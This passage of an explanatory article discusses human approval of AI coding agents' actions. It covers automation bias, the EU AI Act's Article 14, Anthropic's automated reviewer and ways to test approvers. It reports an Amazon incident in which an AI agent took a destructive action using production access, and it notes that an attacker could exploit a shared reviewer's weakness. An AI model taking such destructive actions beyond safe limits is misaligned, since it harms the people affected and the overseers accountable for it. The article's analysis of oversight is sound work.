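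Amazon has a reasonable point about access, because the role determined how much any mistake could destroy, but the agent still matters. As Gizmodo objects, a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent made this one. Amazon also sells such tools, as GeekWire points out, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. Its reply does not specify whether the engineer approved the change at a prompt, so the incident is not clear evidence of automation bias.

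The label "user error" also obscures whose error it was. An engineer may have used the wrong role, but the company decides which roles exist and when a second person must approve a change. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. This adds human approval for a small class of consequential actions, where a reviewer is less likely to face hundreds of routine requests.

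### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must enable these people to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", their possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. These people must also be able to disregard or override that output.

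High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including certain AI systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Under a delay the EU adopted in July 2026, Article 14 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

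Writing code or running commands does not by itself make a general-purpose coding agent high-risk, so Article 14 probably would not apply to a developer who uses one to clean up an online shop's database. It could apply if a company built an agent into software that screens job applicants.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias and divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness may not be enough, since students in Skitka's second flight study still made many errors after hearing about automation bias.

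For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because a second person who only countersigns the first person's decision adds little. But both checks can still fail if both people rely on the same misleading information.

### Should a human still approve?

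The best argument for human approval is that the user knows what they meant. Anthropic's reviewer mostly failed by misjudging whether the user had consented to an action, and the user can answer that directly. They may also know facts that aren't in the session, such as that a database called "test" holds real customer records. A careful person may therefore catch actions that the reviewer would allow. Anthropic concedes that someone who already reviews every action carefully might lose protection by switching to auto mode.

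Human approval also gives someone the authority to refuse. If an automated reviewer has a weakness, an attacker may be able to exploit it in every session that uses that reviewer, whereas people are likely to make different mistakes from one another.

These arguments depend on the person reading the request, understanding it and being able to refuse without being penalised for the delay. Otherwise, approval may protect the company more than the people the action affects. In the example with 10,000 actions, a hurried user would approve about 17 of the 20 dangerous ones, and the log would show that the user consented to each. The company could then blame the user for the damage, even if the prompt showed only the name of a script.

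Amazon defends Kiro partly by pointing to this kind of control. PYMNTS reports that a spokesperson said "Kiro puts developers in control" because they configure what it may do and it asks for authorisation by default. This defence is fair if developers can realistically use that control. Otherwise, it makes them responsible for the agent's actions without giving them much power to prevent harm.

Nominal approval can also displace better safeguards. A company that relies on the permission prompt to prevent deletions may see less reason to keep the agent away from the production database or to test its backups. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking.

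A company can test whether the people approving its agent's actions distinguish dangerous requests from sound ones. It could occasionally replace a real request with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, as the vendor did in Anthropic's study, and compare how often people reject the imitations with how often they reject sound requests. If the two rates are similar, asking people more often is unlikely to help, and the company should restrict what the agent can access.
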